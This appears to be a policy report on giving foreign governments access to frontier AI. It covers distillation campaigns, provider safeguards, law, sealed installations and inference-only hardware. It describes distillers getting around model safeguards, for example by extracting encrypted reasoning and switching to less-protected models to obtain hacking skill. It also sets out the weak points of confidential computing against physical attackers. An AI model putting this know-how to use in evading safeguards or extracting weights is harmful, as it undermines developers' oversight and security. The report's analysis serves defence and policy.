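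Since August, Anthropic has also limited how customers can edit a conversation. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before that reasoning, because such changes are common in distillation campaigns. On several models the rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

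Many honest developers change earlier parts of a conversation too. They shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders, or give the model new tools halfway through a task. They now have to either rewrite their software or let the API discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it can make the model produce many more tokens, which raises the bill. People who use Claude only through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

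The American agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This could be the most dangerous measure for an honest user. A ministry can complain if the provider blocks its requests by mistake, but it may not notice that the answers have become worse and may go on using them to check prescriptions.

Companies can spot some campaigns only by combining what they know. A distiller that uses Claude through both Anthropic and a cloud company leaves part of the evidence with each. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, but CNAS describes several obstacles to doing this routinely. Companies worry that exchanging information with competitors could violate antitrust law, and it is unclear how much they can share under the Stored Communications Act, which limits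 the disclosure of customers' data. Amazon's cloud service also promises customers that it won't show their requests or the model's answers to the model's developer, which matters to customers such as a hospital that sends patients' letters. CNAS therefore proposes a shared database of digital fingerprints that would let companies match suspicious requests without revealing the text.

Providers also lose revenue when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. Anthropic called the lost revenue meaningful and acknowledged that providers have a financial reason to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers.

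None of these measures stops a distiller from buying records of other people's conversations. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on exchanges with Claude that it bought from data vendors. An access deal would have the same gap, because the ministry's hospitals would build up an archive of such records through ordinary use.

### The late-2026 clampdown as a test

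If distillation contributes a lot to Chinese models, cutting it off should slow them down. American companies came close to testing this in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported on 12 October that, according to early evidence, new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) clarifies that this figure refers to the reasoning distillers extracted.

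That is a large reduction, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The remaining extraction could also be enough to matter. Under Lambert's assumption, even 1% of the tokens Alibaba's campaign collected would be 15 to 38 billion, or two to six times the amount of data used to fine-tune R1.

Distillers also turned to other models. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skill from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model, which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected. DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release in September, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report described in Constantin (2026),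 *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. So when one provider protects its model well, the main effect may be that the recipient learns from a different model. However, Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos, which only vetted users can access.

The best evidence of a slowdown is the reported delay of Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that the company had planned to release it in November but missed the date. One unnamed person said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

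This is weak evidence, even if the source is right. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that much larger could easily be delayed for other reasons. A company that has missed a deadline may also prefer to blame its competitors' safeguards. Nobody knows when Z.ai would have finished the model with full access to American outputs.

The American government then made the test harder to interpret by restricting Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power from 19 November. A company with less compute trains more slowly even if it can still distil, and one with less distilled data needs more compute to reach the same result, so we would expect the same delay from either measure. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the source now expects the compute rule to push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot warned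 that its releases could come every twelve months instead of every six, but it was referring only to the loss of overseas compute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two restrictions as a combined blow, which is probably how the companies experience them.

The period between late August and 19 November is slightly more informative, because the safeguards were tightening and the compute rule had not taken effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in that period, only 64 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, so the safeguards had not visibly slowed the company by then. But Moonshot could have collected much of its data before the safeguards tightened, and it could also learn from Astra in the meantime. Models that developers start training in 2027 should provide better evidence, especially if some of those developers have enough chips in China to escape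 the compute rule.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests the company's leaders thought distillation would have saved time. Comparing ByteDance with Moonshot and Z.ai doesn't show how much time, because the companies differ in many other ways.

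### Whether distillation is theft

In a memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. It promised to share information with companies, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren found this underwhelming because exploring measures is not the same as taking them. In July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

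Congress has considered a stronger response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would require the government to identify companies that distil American models without permission and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, but it has not become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. A newer bipartisan bill would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

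Critics of H.R. 8283 object that it relies too heavily on whether a company broke a provider's terms of service. The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) explains that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, and are therefore an unstable basis for federal sanctions. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names, because the government might otherwise rely on claims from the company's American competitors.

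CNAS warns that sanctioning a company by putting it on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist might not stop American providers from serving it, because the department has generally not counted remote use as an export. CNAS proposes that the president close this gap with an emergency order. But the administration has been reluctant to use even the powers it already has. In June, according to Uren, it dropped a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

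Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard way to develop AI. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

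The Chinese defence is right that distillation itself is common practice, though most American companies don't need thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) uses that distinction to argue that the legal wrong is the fraudulent access, not the distillation. Copyright doesn't cover distillation, because distillation can't copy a model's code and American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Patent law doesn't cover it either, since training on a model's answers doesn't by itself reproduce a patented method. Trade secret law doesn't protect a model's ordinary answers, because anyone with an account can see them.

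The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is more promising. Breaking the terms of service usually doesn't violate the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that it covers entering forbidden parts of a system, not misusing permitted access. But a company that loses its account and returns under a false identity may have violated the Act. Sokhansanj therefore wants the government to help companies detect fraud and share information, but opposes any new property right in a model's outputs. Such a right could protect the leading developers from legitimate competition, even though they trained their own models on other people's writing.

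Later disclosures have weakened one part of this argument. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both described campaigns to extract this reasoning, and Anthropic reported that some had succeeded. Because the companies encrypted the reasoning to keep it from customers, it looks much more like a secret than an ordinary answer does, though a court might still reject the claim.

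If a recipient in an access deal distils the model through its own official account, a law against fraudulent access wouldn't cover it, because the recipient uses no false identity. The provider could rely only on the terms of the agreement, which would have to ban distillation and set a penalty that the provider could impose without doing itself too much harm.

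## Local custody of weights, hosted customization and sealed installations

Distillation uses models whose weights never leave the provider. But many governments want the model to run on machines in their own country, and some want to hold the weights themselves. They have several reasons, and a provider can address some of them without giving the weights away.

### Why governments want models at home

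A government that uses a model through an API sends its documents to the provider's computers, and the provider may keep them. In June 2026 Anthropic required that customers' data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). For the health ministry in the earlier example, this would put a month of patients' letters on an American company's servers.

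Defence ministries have more to keep secret. France's armed forces ministry awarded a framework agreement to Mistral, a French AI developer, which said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" to keep critical data under full control (Marchandon, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, Reuters, 2026). The ministry had already named technological sovereignty as an aim when it signed a first agreement with Mistral in March 2025.

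Keeping data at home helps less if a foreign court can order the provider to hand it over. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (3 June 2026), three non-European companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market. The Commission thinks the special European versions of their services don't solve the legal problem.

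The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance and require at least level 1 throughout the public sector. At level 1, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that it has no duty to tell a foreign government about software vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). At level 2, all staff and equipment would have to be in the EU, and a foreign-controlled provider would have to protect the service from foreign sanctions and trade controls.

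Nine days after the Commission published this proposal, the American government used its trade controls to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. European institutions that had Mythos through Project Glasswing, including NATO, lost it without notice (The Next Web, 2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". When the restrictions began to ease, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

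The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Its spokesperson also said the cut-off further illustrates why Europe needs more technological sovereignty, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

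The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the episode as the first use of a "kill switch" on frontier AI and gives two older parallels. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council warns that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a shutdown of American services. A government that wants continuity therefore needs a model that will still run if the provider stops cooperating.

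Armed forces and intelligence agencies also need models that work without an outside connection. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes the French agreement as a three-year contract with options to run Mistral's models on the ministry's premises. France also has Asgard, a classified supercomputer for AI. Army Recognition expects the army's first uses to be mostly office work, such as translating technical manuals and searching maintenance records. *Securing Intelligence*, a paper sponsored by a US Air Force AI programme, argues for disconnected systems in defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

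A foreign defence ministry also can't count on a provider to agree to military work, because a provider can refuse even its own government. According to Bove, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Some governments want to inspect the model, but a customer with an API account can only ask questions and read the answers. With the weights, a government can also measure what happens inside the model, run tests without showing the provider the questions, and make sure nobody has changed the model between tests. The French council complains that the trend against open models makes independent audits harder. It also wants researchers to have access to training data, but the weights wouldn't give them that, because nobody can recover the original documents in full from the weights.

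Adaptation to local language and law is a more ordinary reason. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026) that governments worry about models that learned from foreign data, reflect foreign values and often do worse in local languages. France has tried closed models for some of this work. The Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) covers a trial of proprietary models from the French company Mistral in government software until June 2026. Whether a government will accept a closed model may therefore depend partly on where the provider is based.

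Finally, governments want their own people to learn how to build AI. The French council, noting that France offers few jobs at the frontier, wants public computing power set aside for frontier research. Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination among the three usual motives for benefit-sharing. This is the hardest reason for a provider to accept. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the US government's "sovereign AI" offer lets partners configure AI systems and set the rules that govern them. But the White House science office has not suggested that partners will be able to train frontier-scale models in their own countries.

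### Adapting a model that stays with the provider

Hosted customization gives the recipient a model that fits its own work while the provider keeps the weights. There are three common methods.

With retrieval, the provider leaves the model unchanged. Software divides the recipient's documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It also turns each new request into a list, finds the passages whose lists are closest, and adds their text to the request. If a hospital clerk asks about a prescription, the model receives the relevant page of the national drug list along with the question. When a rule changes, the ministry replaces the page. Retrieval is a good way to adapt a model to local law, because the law changes often and a partly correct answer about it can do harm.

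Retrieval does little to improve a model's style or its command of a language. To improve these, the recipient can fine-tune the model through an API. The recipient uploads example requests with good answers, such as several thousand discharge letters paired with doctors' summaries. The provider trains a copy of the model on these examples and gives the recipient a name to use when calling that copy. Because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, the provider has to screen the examples and test the new version before switching it on.

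A full copy of a large model for every customer would be expensive, so providers can train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A model's weights form large tables of numbers. Suppose one table, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. In a method called low-rank adaptation, the provider leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The adapted model then uses

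W′ = W + BA

in place of W. The thin tables contain 262,144 weights together, about 0.4% as many as W. The provider can keep a separate adapter for each ministry and load it when a request arrives.

An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so a provider in an access deal could give the recipient a copy of its adapter and lose very little. The training examples are more valuable to the recipient, because it can reuse them to fine-tune an open-weight model.

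OpenAI already offers something close to this arrangement through OpenAI for Countries. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 such initiatives under way in June 2026, including six devoted only to education. Partner countries can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, in some cases using national data. Iceland worked with the company on preserving Icelandic and supplied high-quality data in exchange for access. OpenAI has said it isn't trying to help countries own their models.

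Hosted customization meets most of the need for adaptation. It also gives local staff practice in preparing data and testing models, though not in training a model from scratch. To protect data, the provider can store everything inside the recipient's country and encrypt it. Microsoft, for example, lets customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud keep the encryption keys elsewhere and revoke access at any time, so that Microsoft can't read the stored data.

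A model can't summarize a letter without processing its text, so protecting stored files is not enough to hide requests from the provider. The provider could run the model inside hardware that hides requests even from its own staff. Its automatic filters could still work there, but nobody at the company could read a flagged conversation. The provider would therefore lose much of its ability to investigate misuse, which is part of what makes API access safe.

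Hosted customization cannot give a country assured continued access or independence. The provider holds the model, the fine-tuned copy and the adapter, so it or its government can withdraw them all together. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such programmes "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

### How a sealed installation works

In a sealed installation, the model runs on machines in the recipient's country, but the recipient can't read the weights. The seal relies on confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect a running program from the owner of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how these features work on current Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. A provider could use these features in the following steps.

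1. The provider encrypts the weights on its own computers and sends the encrypted file to the recipient's data centre. It keeps the key.
2. The machines start in confidential mode. The main processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the machine's ordinary operating system never has.
3. The processor measures the software it has loaded there, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU issues a similar signed report. This process is called attestation.
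4. The provider's server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. If everything matches, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that only the approved software can read.
5. The software decrypts the weights and starts to answer requests. The hardware encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between one GPU and another.

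The approved software can include the filters the provider uses in its API. If the recipient removes them, the fingerprint changes and the installation doesn't receive the key. The software can also block copying or fine-tuning of the weights. This makes a sealed installation quite different from handing over the weights under a contract that forbids tampering.

Until recently, such protection was hard to use with large models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 test that ran DeepSeek's model inside a protected area on an Intel processor. Ordinary GPUs were about 12 times as fast on average. Nvidia's newer chips extend the protected area to the GPU, so speed is now less of an obstacle.

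A seal doesn't hide the model's answers, so the recipient can still use them to train another model, a process called distillation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes DistilLock, a system designed to run a proprietary teacher model in a protected area on the user's own device and train a student model from it without revealing the teacher's weights. If the provider can't see the requests, it can't look for patterns that reveal a distillation campaign, and would have to build limits on volume into the approved software instead.

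### Who can switch it off

A provider can require a sealed installation to renew its key periodically. If the key expires every 30 days, the provider can end access within 30 days without anyone entering the building. The recipient gets some warning, which is more than Anthropic's foreign customers got in June. But it still can't count on lasting access, because the provider's government could order the company to stop renewing the key, just as it can order it to close an account.

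An offline installation can't get a key from a distant server, so the key has to be stored in the recipient's building. The recipient gains continuity of service and can use the model on a classified network, but the provider can no longer shut it off remotely. The provider could build in an expiry date, but that would require a trustworthy clock inside a machine the recipient controls, and the recipient's armed forces would have a system that might stop working during a war.

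Under a European Commission proposal, a foreign-controlled provider could reach assurance level 3 only if its home government has no power to impose an interruption through it and does not prevent it from supplying cutting-edge technology, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. An access deal that the provider's government can enforce by cutting off service would fail both conditions, so it can't satisfy both sides.

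Companies already sell cloud services on both sides of this divide. Meinhardt and colleagues describe three kinds:

| Kind of service | Who runs it | Examples | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloud with local controls | The foreign company | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The company still has to obey its home country's law |
| Cloud run by a local partner | A national company using foreign technology | S3NS and Bleu in France, built on Google's and Microsoft's technology | The technology itself is still foreign |
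| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Google Distributed Cloud, AWS Top Secret Regions | Possibly a hidden or indirect means of disruption |

Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud company, have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that American law still applies to them. The disconnected clouds offer more continuity, and British intelligence agencies use one from AWS. But Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected such systems really are, because many European defence agencies depend heavily on American cloud companies.

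Some of the OpenAI for Countries projects would also put the company's models in data centres abroad. About half of the 18 initiatives involve Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, whose first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates. A leading developer is therefore willing to run closed models outside its own country. But continuity also faces a simpler threat than a government order, since a company can shelve a project itself, as OpenAI did with Stargate in Britain.

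### Protecting weights from the owner of the building

Companies designed most of these services to protect a customer's data from the cloud company or a foreign state. In an access deal, the services must instead protect the provider's weights from the recipient state, which owns the building, employs the guards and can take as long as it likes to try to extract them.

Confidential computing is weakest against an opponent with physical access to the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that users must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attack, which is why chip makers and cloud companies offer such services together. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about a model with attestation, assumes an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the machine. But it excludes attackers who tap the connection between the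 processor and its memory or swap one GPU for another. Those assumptions are reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, but not for a developer whose machines are in a foreign government's custody.

The GPU's memory is another weak point. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the chip prevents unauthorized programs from reading this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The model needs its weights for every token it writes, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. The weights are therefore unencrypted inside the chip package, protected only by access rules and the difficulty of physically extracting them. Attestation can confirm that the machine loaded the approved software, but not that this software is free of flaws.

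Protecting weights from a state requires at least level 4 security on RAND's five-level scale, and Belfield expects that companies would need help from their own country's security agencies to reach the upper end. A developer trying to reach level 5 at home chooses its own building, staff and guards, but in a sealed installation abroad, the recipient may choose all three. The hardware alone would then have to provide something close to level 5 security, which current hardware doesn't.

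The provider can make up for some of this with inspections. Belfield suggests that auditors could check whether anyone has tampered with AI chips, including their secure areas. A provider could also insist on its own guards, sealed cabinets and alarms that erase the key when someone opens the door. Recipients might accept this for a hospital service, but a disconnected military cloud normally has local staff with security clearance, and no army would let foreign inspectors move freely through it.

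The number of installations matters as well, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose each installation has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. With installations in 20 countries, the chance of at least one loss within five years is

1 − 0.98^(20 × 5) ≈ 87%.

The weights may not need to stay secret for five years. If open-weight models reach the same level in eight months, only losses before then matter, and the chance of at least one falls to about 24%. The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison also applies to other small risks. Sealing is more useful while open models are catching up quickly. If a treaty halted frontier development and the release of strong open models, the seal would have to hold as long as the treaty did.

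The threat of losing later models may also discourage theft. A recipient that breaks the seal gets one model but receives no more if the provider finds out. Because frontier models improve every few months, that loss could outweigh the gain for a state that mainly wants economic benefits, though a state that wants a starting point for its own programme might still accept it. Neither would lose later models if the theft went undetected, so deterrence depends on how likely the provider is to notice.

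### When the recipient holds the weights

If the recipient gets the weights in readable form, by agreement or by theft, the provider loses several forms of control at once.

A provider that hands over a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model. Requests stay on the recipient's machines, and the recipient can remove any filter that isn't part of the weights. Their agreement may still ban certain uses, but the provider has to rely on inspections, informers or the visible results of misuse to detect violations.

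When the recipient holds the weights, the provider can't make it install corrections to the model. After the June jailbreak, Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every Fable 5 user. A recipient with its own copy of the weights might not install such a fix, for instance because it causes too many false alarms. The recipient also loses useful updates if relations with the provider break down.

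The provider also can't take the model back, since it can't verify that the recipient has deleted every copy. A recipient such as a small health ministry is probably worse at protecting the weights than a frontier developer, so criminals who couldn't steal them from the provider might steal them from the ministry.

The largest difference is that a recipient with the weights can retrain the model. It can fine-tune the model on anything, including examples that teach it to answer forbidden requests. The unlearning experiments showed that very little fine-tuning may be enough to restore knowledge the developer tried to remove. The recipient can also use the model as the starting point for a stronger one, or train another model on its output probabilities, which the recipient can see in full.

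Many of the risks of local custody come from the same features that recipients want. A recipient that can retrain a model to teach it a language the provider ignored can also retrain it for hacking. Keeping patients' letters private from the provider also keeps the provider from watching for misuse. This is why it is difficult to reach a compromise over the weights themselves. A contract can forbid some kinds of retraining, but it can't physically prevent them once the recipient has the weights.

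### Which arrangement meets which need

The table compares an ordinary API with the other arrangements. A sealed installation is online if it has to renew its key with the provider, and offline if it doesn't.

| | Ordinary API | Hosted customization | Sealed, online | Sealed, offline | Weights held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of data | No | For stored files | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from foreign law | No | Little | For data, but not for the key | Mostly | Mostly |
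| Continuity | No | No | Until the next key renewal | As long as the machines last | Yes |
| Offline and military use | No | No | Only with a connection | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection of the model | Answers only | Answers only | Answers only | Answers only | Yes, but not of its training data |
| Adaptation | Prompts and retrieval | Yes | If the provider allows it | If the provider allows it | Yes |
| Local skill | Using models | Preparing data and testing | Running the machines | Running the machines | Retraining models |
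| Retained capability | Stored answers | Stored answers and training examples | Stored answers, plus the weights if the seal breaks | A working model, plus the weights if the seal breaks | The whole model, to copy and alter |

An offline seal lets the recipient keep using the model after the deal ends, but as long as the seal holds, the recipient can't copy the model, retrain it or study its weights. This may be acceptable if the provider mainly fears that the recipient will build more powerful AI. But apart from the filters inside it, the seal does little to stop the recipient from using the model for cyberattacks, because the recipient can use it for years without anyone watching.

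A recipient doesn't need the same arrangement for everything. The European Commission expects that most public services won't need the higher assurance levels, and that only levels 3 and 4 would be suitable for the EU's classified information. It also wants public bodies to consider using several suppliers. The health ministry could use a customized frontier model on the provider's computers and keep an open-weight model ready in case the provider cut off access. The replacement would be somewhat worse, but hospitals could keep drafting letters. The armed forces would need an offline system from the start.

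The provider of a sealed system has to choose how capable a model to risk losing. The best model would be the most useful and the most damaging to lose. A model that open-weight systems have already matched doesn't need a seal to protect its capability, because the recipient could download something as good. Sealing is therefore most useful for models between these two. At the lags between frontier and open-weight models measured in 2026, a new frontier model stays in that range for between a few weeks and ten months.

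## Supplying computing power for running models but not for training them

A sealed installation gives the recipient one particular model. Many governments would rather have chips, because they could then choose which models to run. But a chip that runs models can usually train them too. If a provider could supply computing power that only ran models, a country could use AI in every hospital and office without getting much closer to training a frontier model of its own.

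### How training and inference differ

To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, so inference takes about 2 operations per active weight per token. Training starts with the same calculation, then works backward through the model to determine how to change each weight. This takes about 4 more operations, for a total of about 6.

The number of tokens matters far more than this threefold difference. Consider a model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take

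6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The forty hospitals in the earlier example process 20 million tokens a day, which takes 2 × 37 billion × 20 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Suppose a chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of that in practice (its utilisation). One such chip would need about an hour a day to serve the hospitals, but more than 260 years to train the model.

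Utilisation is usually lower in inference, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. It must read all the active weights from memory for each token it writes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. At one byte and two operations per weight, that allows 6.7 trillion operations per second for a single user, less than 1% of what the chip can do. Providers therefore answer many users at once, so each reading of the weights serves all of them.

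Training depends more than inference on fast links between chips. Thousands of chips each process a different part of the data, then combine their corrections to the weights before any of them starts the next step. A step may last only a few seconds, so slow links leave chips idle. Inference can run on small groups of chips. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits on eight chips with 100 gigabytes of memory apiece. A country could install a thousand such groups that never exchange data with one another.

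### Limits built into chips and clusters

A provider could use this difference by supplying chips with slow links. Anyone can measure a chip's link speed before it leaves the factory, without having to monitor how the recipient uses the chip.

The United States tried something similar in October 2022, when it restricted exports of chips that combined high arithmetic speed with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the arithmetic speed but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip for communication. The slow links therefore made about 15% of each chip's processing units unavailable for other work, an inconvenience that didn't prevent the training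 run. In October 2023 the US government dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted chips by their arithmetic performance instead.

Limiting a chip's arithmetic speed works better than limiting its memory, which would slow inference at least as much as training. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China under the 2023 rules, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory faster. It therefore generates answers quickly but trains models slowly, and is about as close to an inference-only chip as anything Nvidia has sold in quantity. Honest users lose some speed on long documents, since processing a prompt takes more arithmetic than generating an answer. Buyers can also get around the limit by ordering more chips, because about seven H20s match one H100 in arithmetic speed.

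A cap on cluster size would limit the use of supplied chips for training. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) proposes chips that communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of others. Each chip would check the identity of the chips it connects to and block fast links to any outside that set. A recipient could own 10,000 chips but link them at high speed only within separate groups.

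The cap would not stop training methods that work over slow links, because it can't cover the ordinary network connections that the groups need to receive requests. It would also raise the cost of legitimate inference. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes groups of 320 chips that generate answers together, because larger groups can serve more users per chip. A cap of eight chips would rule out such groups, while a cap of 320 would allow a fairly large group for training. Repairs would be harder too, since a technician would need permission to replace a broken chip with one from another group. Kulp and colleagues described a design, but there is no sign yet that a major chipmaker is selling it.

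### What a cloud operator can check

If the chips stay in a data centre that the provider or a trusted company runs, the operator can forbid training in the contract and check customers before serving them. It can ask customers who owns them, what they plan to run and how much computing power they want. Cloud companies already ask some of these questions, and the burden on honest customers is mainly paperwork and delay.

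These checks reveal little about what a customer runs, and a customer can conceal its identity by using an intermediary. According to The Business Times, a New York Times investigation found that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A customer could also rent a modest amount of computing power from each of several operators, none of which would see the total.

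An operator can try to recognise training from the power and network data it already collects for billing and maintenance. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls every few seconds. The chips also exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. An inference service for the public is busiest when people are awake, and its groups of chips don't pause in unison. Software could sort workloads by these patterns without reading anyone's documents.

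The patterns are easy to disguise. Some operators already run useless calculations during pauses in training to protect the power grid from sudden swings, which also hides the pattern that training would otherwise show. Legitimate work can also look like training. If a national archive has a model summarise a million old records overnight, its chips run at full capacity for hours with little outside traffic. Nobody appears to have shown that such classification works against a well-funded customer who is trying to evade it.

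### Hardware that accepts only approved models

A chip can't distinguish training a model from running one by the arithmetic alone, because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The provider could instead control which weights the machine loads. Before a model starts, the hardware would compute a fingerprint of the weights and software and compare it with a signed list of approved fingerprints. Training changes the weights at every step, so a partly trained model would never match.

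This is probably the strictest of the proposed limits, since it would block training on the supplied chips at any scale, however the chips were linked. But the health ministry could not run a model it had fine-tuned for its discharge letters until the provider approved the new version, and a hospital's mammography model would need approval too. In effect, another country would decide which AI systems the recipient could run, which is close to the dependence many governments want to escape.

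The existing attestation technology that protects sealed weights can also identify approved weights, but it has the same weaknesses when the machines are in the recipient's own building. The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone further and wired the weights of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip. A recipient could keep such a chip permanently and would have almost nothing to retrain, but would need new hardware to get a better model.

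### Why the line is blurring

These limits depend on training and inference being separate jobs. Reinforcement learning mixes them, because the model generates attempts and is then trained on them. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so a quarter of the arithmetic is inference.

Inference takes a larger share of chip time than of computation. If the chips run at 10% utilisation when generating text and 40% when training on it, each token takes 2 / 0.1 = 20 units of chip time to generate and 6 / 0.4 = 15 to train on, so inference occupies 57% of the time. If the developer discards half of the attempts, for instance because the model solved the problem every time and had no more to learn from it, the share rises to 73%.

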